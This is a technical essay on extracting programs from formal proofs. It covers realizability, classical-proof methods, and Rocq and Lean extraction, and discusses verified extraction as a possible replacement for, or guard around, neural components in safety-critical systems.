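# Program extraction from proofs as an alternative to learned components in safety-critical systems

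## What program extraction is and what it would replace

Program extraction turns a machine-checked proof into a runnable program. It starts with either a proof that some task can be done or a function that a person has written and proved correct inside the proof-checking software. Extraction deletes the parts that serve only as proof and translates the rest into an ordinary programming language. The manual for Rocq, a proof-checking system called Coq until 2025, lists OCaml, Haskell and Scheme as the main target languages.

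Program extraction is attractive for safety-critical systems, those whose failure can kill people or wreck equipment, because it produces programs that have been proved correct. *QED at Large*, a survey of the field (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), describes a formal proof of correctness as covering all possible inputs, whereas tests only sample them. Some safety-critical systems now contain learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from trained parameters rather than code written by an engineer. A learned component does not come with such a proof, so the idea is to replace it with a proved program where one can do the job.

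### The largest element of a list

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must do. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the specification requires that the list is not empty and sets two conditions on the result: it is in the list, and no element of the list exceeds it. For the list 3, 8, 5, the number 3 meets the first condition on the result and 1,000 meets the second, but only 8 meets both. An example file in Debian's package of the verification tool Dafny uses this specification and includes a theorem that any two numbers satisfying both conditions for the same list are equal, so the specification allows only one answer. Somebody still had to choose the two conditions, and no tool can check whether they match what the user had in mind.

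A proof assistant is software in which people write definitions and proofs and the machine checks every step. The best-known are Rocq, Lean, Isabelle and Agda. A small part of the program, the kernel, does the checking. Ringer and colleagues restrict the term "proof assistant" to systems that have a kernel, and they cite a 2003 attempt to make a proof checker as small as possible, which took under 2,700 lines of code. If the kernel is correct, mistakes in the rest of the system, including the procedures that search for proofs, cannot let a false proof through. Asperti (2017), in *Automatic Verification and Interactive Theorem Proving*, explains that this division works because a given proof can be checked by following it step by step, whereas no algorithm can always complete the search for one. It also means that the kernel checks proofs in the same way whether a person or a language model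 wrote them.

A constructive proof shows that something exists and also gives a way to find it. For the list, the proof goes by induction on length. If the list has a single element a, then a is the largest. Otherwise the list is some a followed by a non-empty remainder m. Since m is shorter, it has a largest element b. Compare the two: if a ≤ b, then b is the largest element of the whole list, and if not, a is. Anyone who reads these sentences as instructions already has a program:

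```
largest [a]      = a
largest (a :: m) = let b = largest m in
                   if a <= b then b else a
```

(The notation `a :: m` means the list with first element a and remainder m.) The full proof also proves that the chosen number is in the longer list and that no element of that list exceeds it. The program doesn't need these parts of the proof to run, so extraction drops them.

A proof by contradiction could establish the same theorem. Suppose a list had no largest element. Then every element would have a larger one in the list, and we could keep moving to larger elements forever, which is impossible in a finite list. The argument is sound, but as it stands it gives no procedure for finding the largest element.

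### Three routes to proved software

Engineers can reach a proved program by three routes, which differ in what a person writes first: a proof, a function, or ordinary code.

In program extraction, a tool generates the program from a proof, so nobody writes it by hand. *Extraction in Coq* (Letouzey, 2008) demonstrates this with whole-number division. The theorem is that for all x and y with y not zero, there is a z such that z·y ≤ x < (z + 1)·y. The proof takes about ten lines of commands. If x < y, z is zero. If y ≤ x, z is one more than the answer for x − y, which is smaller than x. Extraction turns this proof into a one-line OCaml function that divides by repeated subtraction. The Rocq manual has a similar theorem that also yields the remainder, and its extracted program, given 173 and 15, returns the quotient 11 and the remainder 8.

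This is the purest form of the idea, but it has the weakest practical record. Letouzey found that functions built as proofs were hard to read and maintain, and that in practice they almost always failed to compute inside Coq. His worst case was CoRN, a large library of constructive mathematics from Nijmegen. It includes a constructive proof of the fundamental theorem of algebra, that every non-constant polynomial has a complex root, so in principle it also contains a root-finding program. By the time he wrote, every attempt to compute approximate roots from it had failed. In *Practical Foundations of Mathematics*, Paul Taylor complained more generally that people had to add so much detail to a proof before extracting a program that writing the program would have been easier, though he allowed that somebody might one day automate adding the detail. Research on this approach continues. *Verified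 Program Extraction in Number Theory* (2025) applies it to theorems about prime factorisation in Minlog, a proof assistant designed around reading proofs as programs.

In the function route, an engineer writes the program first, then states its specification as a theorem and proves it separately. Proof assistants such as Rocq and Lean allow this because one can both compute and prove in their languages. Lean's standard library handles the list example this way in *Init.Data.List.MinMax*. Its function `List.max` takes a list and a proof that the list is not empty, so callers cannot use it without that proof. The specification is a separate theorem, which states that the result equals `a` exactly when `a` is in the list and every `b` in the list satisfies `b ≤ a`.

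The drawback is that the function has to be written in a form the proof assistant accepts. Coq requires every function to terminate, so it rejects the obvious definition of division by repeated subtraction, which would run forever when dividing by zero. One of Letouzey's remedies is to add a counter that limits the number of subtractions. Dividing 5 by 0 then returns 5, which is harmless as long as the specification excludes division by zero and every caller respects it.

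Most of the "extracted" software in use was written directly as functions. The leading example is CompCert, which compiles C, the usual language of embedded software, into machine instructions and has been used in aviation. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, reports writing most of it as functions in Coq and using extraction to generate the executable. Letouzey called that extraction rather straightforward because the functions were already plain programs. Mullen, Pernsteiner and colleagues (2018), in *Œuf*, point to a wide range of other verified systems written in Coq's programming language during the preceding decade.

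The word "extracted" can therefore mislead, because in these cases a person designed the program and the proof stayed in the proof assistant. Extraction by itself also guarantees nothing about the result. Letouzey's first version of division, for example, is extracted to OCaml without any theorem about it. Any guarantee depends on which theorem somebody proved about the function before extracting it. The usual phrase "correct by construction" describes a program that comes into being together with its proof, so it fits the proof route exactly and the function route more loosely. The two routes can also be mixed. With a Coq extension called Russell, an engineer writes the body of the function as code, puts the specification in its type, and then proves the conditions that the system generates. For division, Letouzey got the same OCaml code from this mixed style as from the pure proof.

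The remaining route is after-the-fact verification, which proves a property of existing code. The Dafny file shows such a proof for a loop that finds the largest element of a list. The loop starts with the first element as its candidate and replaces it whenever it meets a larger one. The programmer annotates the loop with invariants, statements that hold before and after every pass: the candidate is in the list, and no element so far exceeds it. Once the loop has covered the whole list, these invariants match the specification. Here the code and annotations are in one file, but the same reasoning applies to a loop that somebody wrote years earlier. (Ringer and colleagues class Dafny as a program verifier and exclude it from their definition of a proof assistant.) The code can stay in a conventional language, with changing variables and manual memory management, but the proof then has to account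 for both. This is one reason Leroy preferred to write the compiler in Coq, which he called an "attractive alternative" to proving conventional code.

On any of these routes, a proof about a program does not by itself guarantee how the machine running it will behave. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to apply to the running system: specification, kernel, extraction, compiler, unproved code and hardware. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, believing a theorem requires trusting only a kernel, but relying on a compiled program also requires trusting the compiler. *Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml* states that virtually every project that relies on extraction connects the extracted program to unverified code.

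### A short history

The theory behind program extraction dates from the 1930s, when Haskell Curry noticed that logical axioms resemble the types of programs. In 1969 William Howard developed this into a general correspondence in which a proof of a statement is a program of the matching type. Robert Constable's group at Cornell built the proof assistant Nuprl on that principle and described it in *Implementing Mathematics with The Nuprl Proof Development System* (Constable, Allen and colleagues, 1985). Asperti credits Nuprl with the first real use of program extraction, though its users could also write a function and prove it correct afterwards. *Extraction de programmes dans le calcul des constructions* (Paulin-Mohring, 1989) supplied the extraction method for the logic behind Coq. Letouzey redesigned it in the early 2000s for Coq 7.0, removing several restrictions. The Coq manual's emphasis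 changed in those years. In one edition, *Chapter 21 Extraction of programs in Objective Caml and Haskell* (Filliâtre and Letouzey) described extracting programs "from the proofs of their specifications". In the next, Filliâtre and Letouzey wrote "either Coq functions or Coq proofs". Isabelle gained a comparable code generator in 2002. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to Lean's reference manual. Its fourth version is also a programming language, and *The Lean 4 Theorem Prover and Programming Language* (de Moura and Ullrich) describes a system rewritten in Lean itself.

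### Two kinds of learned code

"Untrusted learned code" can mean either a neural network that runs inside the deployed system, for example to recognise a runway in a camera image or choose an evasive manoeuvre, or ordinary source code that a language model wrote during development. The case for proofs differs between the two.

Model-written source code is the easier case because engineers can prove things about it as they would about a colleague's code, though it often needs checking. In vibe coding, a term from Andrej Karpathy, a developer describes a program in plain language and accepts what the model returns with little or no review, and may never read the code. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) collects evidence that such programs can pass standard benchmarks and then fail stronger tests. It concludes that they carry no evidence a certification authority could use, so it runs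 them through a chain of verification tools. Engineers can also ask the model for the proof. In vericoding, as *Case study* (2026) defines it, the user supplies a formal specification and the model returns a program with a machine-checkable proof that the program meets it. An early measurement, *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), found success rates from 27% in Lean to 82% in Dafny, mostly on tasks that fit in under 100 lines, and predicted rapid improvement. With such a proof, nobody needs to trust the model, but the result is only as good as the specification, which takes an expert to write.

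A deployed network's behaviour is determined by a large collection of trained numbers, not by source text of that kind. An engineer who wants assurance about the network can replace it, verify it as a network, or guard it.

Replacing a learned component means specifying its job and extracting a program from a proof that the specification can be met. A specification for finding the largest element of a list takes two lines, but there is no accepted specification, in terms of pixels, for "there is a pedestrian in this picture". The prospects are better where good physical models exist, and some regulators already favor such models. According to *GURU* (2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stated in a 2024 assessment that it expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety.

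Verifying the network means keeping it and proving a property of the function it computes, for example that no small change to a given input alters the output. Such proofs are hard to scale. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) considers complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts infeasible, and recommends limiting what those parts may do.

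The standard form of guarding is the Simplex architecture, which GURU traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an unverified high-performance controller that runs the system in normal conditions, alongside a simple, verifiable backup. A runtime monitor, a small program that watches the system's state, switches control to the backup when the system approaches an unsafe region. Aerospace engineers have used this pattern in flight control and spacecraft. The guard secures only the safety condition. The network may still perform badly inside the safe region, and a monitor that switches too readily loses the performance that was the reason for using a network.

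Even in a system that keeps its network, the monitor and the backup that guard it are natural candidates for extraction, because they must be correct and their jobs are small and precise enough to specify.

If language models can write proofs cheaply, they would provide the automation that Taylor hoped for, and engineers might be able to afford proved programs for jobs they now give to neural networks. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed going further and using AI to turn what a network has learned into verified code. It is still unclear where a proved program can replace a learned component, what it would cost, and whether AI-written proofs change the answer.

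## How a proof becomes a program

The proof about the largest element of a list became a program because a reader could follow its sentences as instructions. A tool needs a rule for every form of statement and every kind of proof step, plus a theorem that the resulting program is always correct. A second example of these rules uses the statement that every whole number n has a square root rounded down, which is a whole number r with r² ≤ n < (r+1)². For n = 10 the root is 3, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16.

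### Statements as types

A type describes a kind of data, such as whole numbers, pairs of numbers, or functions from numbers to numbers. Under the correspondence that Curry noticed and Howard generalised, a statement is also a type and its proofs are the data of that type:

- A proof of "A and B" is a pair: a proof of A and a proof of B.
- A proof of "A or B" is a tag for one side, with a proof of that side.
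- A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- A proof of "for all x, A(x)" is a function that takes a value x and returns a proof of A(x).
- A proof of "there is an x with A(x)" is a value together with a proof that A holds for it.

Concluding B from A and "if A then B" amounts to calling a function, and a proof by induction is a recursive function. A complete proof becomes a single expression. Wiesnet (2026) writes proofs in arithmetic this way in *On the Limits of Recursive Characterizations in the Refined A-Translation*.

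A constructive proof of the square-root theorem can be read as a function that takes n and returns a number r and a proof that r² ≤ n < (r+1)². Given 10, it returns 3 and a proof that 9 ≤ 10 < 16, though only the 3 is needed when the program runs.

### Realizability and the soundness theorem

Georg Kreisel introduced a way to separate the data from the evidence in 1959, under the name modified realizability. A realizer is a program that carries the computational content of a proof. For each statement A, Kreisel defined a second statement, "t realizes A", which spells out what the program t must do. Hirst and Mummert (2010), in *Reverse mathematics and uniformity in proofs without excluded middle*, give the clauses:

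- An atomic statement, such as 9 ≤ 10, needs no data. Its realizer is empty, and "realizes" just means that the statement is true.
- (s, t) realizes A ∧ B if s realizes A and t realizes B.
- (z, s, t) realizes A ∨ B if z is a number such that s realizes A when z = 0, and t realizes B when z ≠ 0.
- t realizes A → B if, for every s that realizes A, t(s) realizes B.
- t realizes ∀y A(y) if, for every y, t(y) realizes A(y).
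- (z, t) realizes ∃y A(y) if t realizes A(z).

For the square-root theorem, the "for all" clause makes the realizer a function of n, and the "there is" clause makes that function return a number. The remaining two inequalities need no data. So a realizer is a function f from numbers to numbers such that f(n)² ≤ n < (f(n)+1)² for every n, which is the specification of a square-root program.

The soundness theorem states that every constructive proof of A yields a term t, and that the formal system can prove that t realizes A. *Intuitionistic Fixed Point Logic* (2020) describes this as the theoretical foundation of program extraction. The proof of soundness assigns a piece of program to each kind of proof step. In *Refined program extraction from classical proofs* (Berger, Buchholz and Schwichtenberg, 2002), an assumption becomes a variable, reasoning from an assumption becomes a function,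 using an implication becomes a function call, and induction becomes recursion. Steps that establish only atomic facts add nothing to the program. The resulting programs are in System T, a small language in which recursion can only count down from a given number, so they all terminate.

The theorem also holds if the proof uses the axiom of choice, which turns "for every x there is a y" into a function that picks a y for each x. The axiom is a strong assumption in a classical setting, but here it requires no extra assumption because a realizer of "for every x there is a y" is already such a function.

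Berger (2011), in *From Coinductive Proofs to Exact Real Arithmetic*, points out that a true statement without computational content, such as a law of algebra, can be assumed as an axiom because it contributes nothing to the program. Berger gives the square-root statement as an example of a true statement that may not be assumed, because without a proof there would be no program to extract.

### One theorem, three programs

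Kreitz's *Derivation of a Fast Integer Square Root Algorithm* proves the square-root theorem several times in Nuprl and extracts a program from each proof.

The obvious proof is by induction on n. The root of 0 is 0. For larger n, let r be the root of n − 1. If (r+1)² ≤ n, then r + 1 is the root of n, and otherwise r still is. Extraction gives:

```
sqrt 0 = 0
sqrt n = if (r+1)^2 <= n then r+1 else r
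         where r = sqrt (n-1)
```

The base case has become the first line, the induction hypothesis the recursive call, and the case distinction the `if`. Given 10, the program calls itself down to 0 and then works back up:

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| root | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

It takes ten steps, and for n in general it takes n.

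A faster program comes from another form of induction. To prove something for every n, it is enough to prove it for 0 and to derive it for n from the case of n/4, rounded down. Let r be the root of n/4. Then r² ≤ n/4 < (r+1)², and multiplying by four gives (2r)² ≤ n < (2r+2)². (The rounding does no harm, because r is a whole number.) The root of n must therefore be 2r or 2r + 1, and one comparison decides which:

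```
sqrt 0 = 0
sqrt n = if (2*r+1)^2 <= n then 2*r+1 else 2*r
         where r = sqrt (n/4)
```

Given 10, this program takes two steps, calling itself on 2 and then on 0. The root of 0 is 0. For 2, the candidate 1 fits because 1² ≤ 2, so the root is 1. For 10, the candidate 3 fits because 3² ≤ 10, so the root is 3. For n = 1,000,000, this program needs ten steps, while the earlier one needs a million.

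The two formal proofs are almost identical. Kreitz changed the induction principle, replaced r by 2r in a few places, and left the rest to the same automatic procedure. Another of his proofs yields a program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until the next square exceeds n, which takes about √n steps.

So the choice of proof determines the algorithm, though soundness guarantees that all three programs satisfy the same theorem. Careless details in a proof also carry over to the program. *Extraction of Efficient Programs in IΣ1-arithmetic* (2019) shows an extracted division program that checks at every step whether the divisor is zero, because the proof did too. The fact that a kernel accepts a proof is therefore no evidence that the extracted program is fast. A language model asked to prove the square-root theorem could return any of these proofs, and the kernel would accept them all.

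### What extraction deletes

The programs above return only a number. Kreitz also shows that if the proof assistant treats "there is an r" as an ordinary pair, the extracted program returns r along with a proof that r is the root, and builds such a proof at every step. To avoid this, a proof assistant needs a way to mark what is data and what is only evidence.

Rocq marks what extraction should keep by the universe a type belongs to. Statements belong to `Prop` and data to `Type`, and extraction deletes everything in `Prop`. Users can write "there is an r with this property" in either universe. The version `exists r, ...` is in `Prop`, so extraction deletes all of it, including r. The version `{r | ...}` is in `Type`, so extraction keeps r and deletes only the proof that r has the property. A user who wants to extract a square-root program therefore has to prove the second version.

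"Or" also has two versions, one in `Prop` and one in `Type`. Ringer and colleagues use both universes in a program that decides whether a string matches a pattern. The rules defining a match are in `Prop`. The matcher's result has the type `{match} + {no match}`, which is in `Type`, and each answer includes a proof that it is correct. Extraction removes the proofs and leaves a plain yes or no.

Extraction can safely delete proofs only if no program depends on their contents. Rocq therefore does not let a program inspect a proof in `Prop` to decide which data to return. For example, given a proof in `Prop` that "n is even or n is odd", a program may not return 0 or 1 depending on which side the proof established, because extraction would delete the proof it needs to check. The same proof can still be used inside other proofs, since extraction deletes those too.

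The rule has an exception, which Rocq users call singleton elimination. A program may inspect a proof in `Prop` if such a proof can have at most one form and contains only other proofs, because inspecting it then gives the program no information. Equality qualifies, so a program can use a proof that two types are equal to treat data of one type as data of the other. Falsity also qualifies, since it has no proofs. A program uses it to dismiss a case that cannot arise. *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (Annenkov, Milo and colleagues, 2022) describes how extraction fills such a branch with an exception or an endless loop.

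The fast square root often depends on this exception. Rocq's termination check rejects the recursive call on n/4. A standard remedy is to make the function recurse over a proof that the chain n, n/4, n/16 and so on ends. Such a proof has only one possible form, so Rocq allows this recursion. Extraction then removes the proof and leaves the short program shown above.

This also explains why the Rocq manual warns that inconsistent logical axioms can lead to extracted programs that are wrong or never stop. If a user adds an axiom stating that a chain of calls ends, and it does not, extraction deletes the false axiom and keeps the loop. When an axiom stands for data rather than a logical fact, the user has to write the code for it by hand. Until then, the extracted program contains an exception labeled "AXIOM TO BE REALIZED".

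Lean has the same two universes, the same restriction and a similar exception, but it differs from Rocq in three ways. Its kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, whereas Rocq does so only in a separate universe called `SProp`. Lean has no separate extraction command, because its ordinary compiler deletes proofs and types when it generates C code. Its libraries also freely use a form of the axiom of choice that produces data from just a proof that such data exist. No program can do that in general, so users must label any definition that relies on the axiom for data `noncomputable`, and the compiler generates no code for that definition.

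Other systems allow finer control. Minlog has two versions each of "and", "or" and "there is", one with computational content and one without, and the user chooses between them line by line. Berger shows the effect of such choices with the statement that every natural number x equals 2y or 2y + 1 for some y. In his system a quantifier alone has no computational content, so the extracted program returns only whether x is even. With the added condition that y is a natural number, the program also returns y, which is half of x rounded down.

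### Why excluded middle gives no program

Most mathematicians accept the law of excluded middle, which states that every statement is either true or false. The soundness theorem cannot cover this law because of the halting problem. Excluded middle implies that every program p either stops or runs forever. By the clauses for "for all" and "or", a realizer of this statement would take any p and return 0 if p stops and some other number if it does not. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

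Statements about existence face the same obstacle. Berger and colleagues use an example from Kreisel, rephrased here in terms of halting: for every program p there is a number y such that, if p ever stops, it stops within y steps. The classical proof takes y to be the number of steps p runs if it stops, and 0 if it never stops. But a program that computed y from p would solve the halting problem, since one could run p for y steps and check whether it had stopped. The halting problem is unsolvable, so no proof of this theorem can yield such a program. Powell (2022), in *Proof Mining*, gives an example closer to ordinary calculus. Ernst Specker showed in 1949 that some computable, increasing, bounded sequences of fractions converge at a rate that no program can compute.

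Excluded middle does not block extraction when a program can test the statement. The square-root proofs use "(r+1)² ≤ n or not", which a program can decide by comparing the two numbers. But no algorithm can identify all such cases. Wiesnet proves that no procedure can decide, for an arbitrary statement A, whether constructive arithmetic proves "A or not A", because it would again solve the halting problem. In Rocq, one can also assume excluded middle as an axiom in `Prop`, where the restriction on inspecting proofs prevents any program from branching on it.

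### Recovering programs from classical proofs

Classical proofs do yield programs for statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that P(x, y)", where a program can check P. Many input-output specifications have this form, including the one for square roots. *The Computational Content of Classical Proofs* (Grathwohl, 2013) presents Kreisel's 1958 theorem that classical and constructive arithmetic prove exactly the same statements of this form.

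Some program must exist, because one can test y = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the classical proof guarantees that the search ends. This search uses nothing else from the proof, but two other methods use more of it.

Harvey Friedman published the A-translation in 1978, and Albert Dragalin discovered it independently. It starts from the negative translation, which rewrites "there is an x with A" as "it is not the case that A fails for every x" and treats "or" similarly. The negative translation turns any classical proof into a constructive proof of a weaker statement. For a specification, the weaker statement is that a contradiction follows if no y passes the check. The A-translation then recovers the original statement from the weaker one.

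Returning to the square root, we can prove by contradiction that every n has one. Suppose that n has no root. Then, by induction, no square exceeds n: 0² does not, and if m² does not, then neither does (m+1)², because otherwise m would be the root. But (n+1)² exceeds n, a contradiction.

This argument does not provide a root. Friedman's idea is to replace "contradiction" throughout the proof with the desired statement, "n has a root". The proof still works because it uses no special properties of contradictions. The opening assumption, "if any number is a root of n, contradiction", becomes "if any number is a root of n, then n has a root", which is trivially true. The claim that no square exceeds n meant "for every m, if m² exceeds n, contradiction". It becomes "for every m, if m² exceeds n, then n has a root", and its realizer is a function that takes m and returns a root. The induction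 shows how to compute this function. For m = 0, it can return anything, because 0² never exceeds n. For m + 1, it tests whether m² exceeds n. If so, it returns its answer for m. Otherwise, it returns m, which is the root.

The proof applied the claim to n + 1, so for n = 10 the program starts from 11. It tests 10², 9² and so on down to 3², the first square that does not exceed 10, and returns 3 after eight tests. The program is correct but slow, and the proof again determined the algorithm.

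The replacement can fail if the specification or a lemma mentions contradiction, because the meaning of that formula then changes too. Friedman's original method avoids this by inserting double negations throughout, but Berger and colleagues warn that a program extracted from the result easily becomes "a mess". They refine the method by identifying classes of formulas, called definite and goal formulas, for which the replacement is safe with few or no double negations. From a classical proof that the Fibonacci numbers exist, they extract a short and surprisingly efficient program. Wiesnet has since proved that no algorithm can recognise every formula for which the replacement would be safe, so any such list of classes is incomplete.

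Miquel's *Relating classical realizability and negative translation for existential witness extraction* connects Friedman's method to call/cc, a feature of some programming languages that lets a program return to an earlier point and continue from there with a different value. On this reading, a program that uses "A or not A" first proceeds as if A were false. If a later step produces evidence for A, the program jumps back and takes the other branch.

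Kurt Gödel's Dialectica interpretation, published in 1958, works differently. It rewrites every statement A in the form "there is an x such that for all y, A′(x, y)", where a program can check A′. Here x is a witness for A and y is a possible counterexample. The clause for implication is the distinctive one. Suppose that B becomes "there is a u such that for all v, B′(u, v)". As Hirst and Mummert give it, a realizer of A → B consists of two functions U and Y such that, for all x and v:

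A′(x, Y(x, v)) → B′(U(x), v)

U turns a witness for A into a witness for B, and Y turns a counterexample to B into a counterexample to A. Modified realizability has only the first of these functions. With both, the interpretation can also justify Markov's principle, which lets one use a proof that a search cannot fail to conclude that it succeeds. Combined with the negative translation, this gives the extraction theorem that Powell states: if classical arithmetic proves "for every u there is a v with Q(u, v)", and Q contains no quantifiers, then there is a term t of System T for which constructive arithmetic proves Q(u, t(u)) for every u.

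Powell illustrates the Dialectica interpretation with the drinkers' paradox: in any pub there is somebody such that, if that person is drinking, everybody is. If everybody is drinking, that person can be anyone, and otherwise it can be anyone who is not drinking. In a pub with infinitely many customers, no program can make that choice. If the customers are numbered and P(n) means "customer n is drinking", the Dialectica interpretation replaces the paradox with a weaker claim: for any function g there is an n such that, if P(n), then P(g(n)). A program can find n by testing only whether P(g(0)) holds. If it does, n = 0 works. If it does not, n = g(0) works trivially, because that customer isn't drinking.

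The weaker claim suffices whenever a proof uses the paradox to reach a statement that a program can check. In Powell's example, the statement is that for every u there is a v such that P(v) implies P(u^(v+7)). The classical proof uses the customer that no program can find. The extracted program only tests P(u⁷), and returns 0 if it holds and u⁷ if it does not. It needs the paradox for only one other customer rather than for all of them.

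Helmut Schwichtenberg's logic group in Munich built Minlog in the 1990s to extract programs from proofs. *Verified Program Extraction in Number Theory* describes how Minlog computes the type of the realizer from the theorem, and then the program from the proof. The soundness theorem guarantees that there is a proof that the program realizes the theorem. According to *Extracting verified decision procedures* (2015), Minlog generates this proof automatically, so the user does not have to trust the extraction algorithm, but the proof covers Minlog's internal version of the program and not the exported Haskell code. For classical proofs, the University of Munich manual *Computational content of classical proofs* lists commands that test whether a formula is a definite formula or a goal formula and construct the proofs that the refined A-translation needs.

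The requirement that a program can check P excludes many statements about real numbers. Hirst and Mummert consider the theorem that every 2×2 matrix has a Jordan decomposition, a standard simplified form. For the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (z, 1), the top right entry of this form is 0 if z = 0 and 1 for any other z, however small. A program that computed the form would have to decide whether z is exactly zero, but approximations of z can never confirm that it is. Hirst and Mummert prove that a strong constructive system cannot prove the theorem, although a weak classical one can. A specification for a controller that works with measured quantities therefore has to allow tolerances where a textbook theorem uses exact equality.

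### What the theory leaves open

Soundness guarantees a correct answer after finitely many steps, but sets no useful limit on how many. The program's speed depends as much on how the proof represents numbers as on the induction it uses. Proofs are simplest when numbers are built by repeatedly adding one to zero, so that 1,000 takes a thousand applications of "one more than". However, the running time of programs extracted from such proofs grows at least in proportion to the size of the number. *Verified Program Extraction in Number Theory* therefore repeats many of its proofs for binary numbers, where 1,000 takes ten digits, although this makes the proofs longer. Switching to a faster representation after extraction doesn't fix a slow algorithm. According to the Rocq manual, extracted multiplication still takes quadratic time if a user replaces the original numbers with OCaml's built-in integers.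 The soundness theorem also doesn't cover this replacement, because OCaml's integers have a maximum, unlike the numbers in the proof.

The theory also cannot establish that the specification is the right one. Ringer and colleagues suggest two checks for their pattern matcher. One is to prove that the definition of "match" gives the expected result in familiar cases, for example that "aaab" matches the pattern a\*b and that "ab" does not match b\*. The other is to connect the definition to an independent library that formalises the same notion, so that an error would go unnoticed only if it occurred in both.

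The theorem is about numbers, and its proof doesn't guarantee that those numbers describe the physical world correctly. Suppose a vehicle computes its highest safe speed as √(2ad), where d is the distance to an obstacle and a is the deceleration its brakes can achieve. An extracted program will return the correct root of its input, rounded down, which errs on the safe side. But if a is the value for a dry road and the road is wet, the computed speed will be too high for the vehicle to stop in time.

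## From extracted program to running code: what must be trusted and how fast it runs

The soundness theorem covers a program inside a formal system. But before the square-root program can run in a vehicle, somebody has to translate it, compile it to machine code and connect it to the sensors and brakes.

Rocq's standard extractor is OCaml code that nobody has verified. Letouzey argued on paper that the extraction method is correct, but Yannick Forster, Matthieu Sozeau and Nicolas Tabareau point out in *Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml* that the code has changed since then. In 2024 they published a replacement that they wrote and proved correct in Rocq.

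### From Rocq to machine code

Suppose an engineer writes the slow square-root program in Rocq as an ordinary function from numbers to numbers and proves its specification as a separate theorem.

The new pipeline needs this function as data, so a step called quotation copies it from Rocq's internal memory into a syntax tree, which other Rocq programs can take apart. Quotation is written in OCaml and has not been proved correct. If it produced the tree of a slightly different function, every later step would correctly compile the wrong program. In *Misquoted No More*, Andrici, Pribisova and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no proof assistant or similar language with a verified quotation step, and that an attempt at one for Rocq had made little progress in the three years to February 2026.

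Erasure then removes types and proofs, producing a program in λ□ ("lambda-box"), a minimal language without types. For example, `fun n : nat => ...` becomes `λn. ...`. If the engineer had written a function that returns 3 together with a proof that 9 ≤ 10 < 16, erasure would turn this pair into (3, □), where □ is a placeholder for deleted material. Dima (2025), in *Compiling Lean programs with Rocq's extraction pipeline*, notes that erasure cannot drop proofs entirely when the target language evaluates arguments before calling a function, as OCaml does. Some functions take a proof that cannot exist, such as a proof of a contradiction, so their bodies should never run. If erasure deleted that argument, the body would run without waiting for a call.

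*Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) lists a proof that erasure is sound among the project's results. For plain data such as numbers, if a program evaluates to v, the erased program evaluates to the erased form of v. The proof relies on a formal description of Coq's logic written in Coq. According to *Verified Extraction and Type-Checking for Coq in Coq* (Arends, 2025), the project assumes that evaluating a well-typed Coq program always terminates. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Coq cannot prove its own logic consistent.

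The next language is Malfunction, which is very close to the OCaml compiler's internal language. Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau chose it because OCaml has no formal definition, so nobody could state a theorem about what an OCaml program does. Rocq also allows functions that OCaml's type system cannot express, such as one that returns a boolean for 0 and a number for every other input. The standard extraction gets these past the OCaml type checker by inserting `Obj.magic`, which skips the check at that point. Malfunction doesn't need this because it has no types.

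λ□ and Malfunction still differ a good deal, and the pipeline closes the gap in small passes. One drops type parameters, for example, and another replaces Coq's restricted form of recursion with the ordinary one. For each pass there is a proof that if a program evaluates to some value, the transformed program evaluates to a corresponding value. The developers also had to prove that the output of each pass meets the conditions of the next.

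Finally, the Malfunction and OCaml compilers produce machine code. Neither this step nor OCaml's runtime system, which includes the garbage collector that reclaims memory, has been proved correct. Dima says only the compiler must be trusted. Annenkov and colleagues, who build on the same erasure step, say quotation must be trusted too, which seems more careful.

Arends states the main theorem for any well-typed Coq program t whose type is first-order, meaning plain data with no functions inside. If t reduces to v, and v cannot be reduced further, then the compiled t, started in any memory state h, evaluates to the compiled v and leaves the memory in state h. For example, if t is `sqrt 10` and v is 3, the theorem guarantees that the compiled program returns OCaml's representation of 3.

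The theorem assumes that no data type in the program's environment takes a parameter. This excludes Coq's standard lists, which take the type of their elements as a parameter. The pipeline still compiles lists, but the theorem does not cover them. Like the soundness theorem, it also sets no limit on time or memory, so the slow square-root program, which makes a million nested calls for n = 1,000,000, could exhaust the stack of a real machine.

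### Calls to and from unproved code

Extracted code must represent data the same way as the handwritten code linked to it. Handwritten OCaml code uses OCaml's own booleans and lists, so users tell the standard extraction to substitute them for Coq's, as Software Foundations' *Extract* shows. Coq's definition of the booleans puts true before false and OCaml's puts false before true, so a careless substitution would swap the two values. According to MetaRocq's *Verified Extraction from Rocq to OCaml* (2022), the new pipeline reorders them in a pass that has a proof.

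Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau also prove that if an extracted function takes and returns only first-order data, as the square-root function does, any OCaml code of the right type can safely supply its input.

The guarantee fails for functions that take other functions as input. Arends gives an example in which a Coq function receives a true-or-false function f and calls it twice. One call selects a value, either the identity function if f returns true or the number 0 if it returns false. The other call determines whether the program applies that value as a function (if f returns true) or ignores it (if f returns false). This is safe in Coq, where a function always returns the same output for the same input. But an OCaml function can keep state between calls. If f returns false the first time and true afterwards, the extracted program selects 0, tries to apply it as a function, and crashes.

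A sensor behaves like this f, since two readings a millisecond apart can differ. A runtime monitor has a first-order interface if it receives readings as numbers and returns yes or no. If it instead receives a function for querying the sensor, its interface is higher-order and neither theorem covers it. The developers therefore advise users, in MetaRocq's *Library Malfunction.Examples.simple.tutorial*, to export only first-order types.

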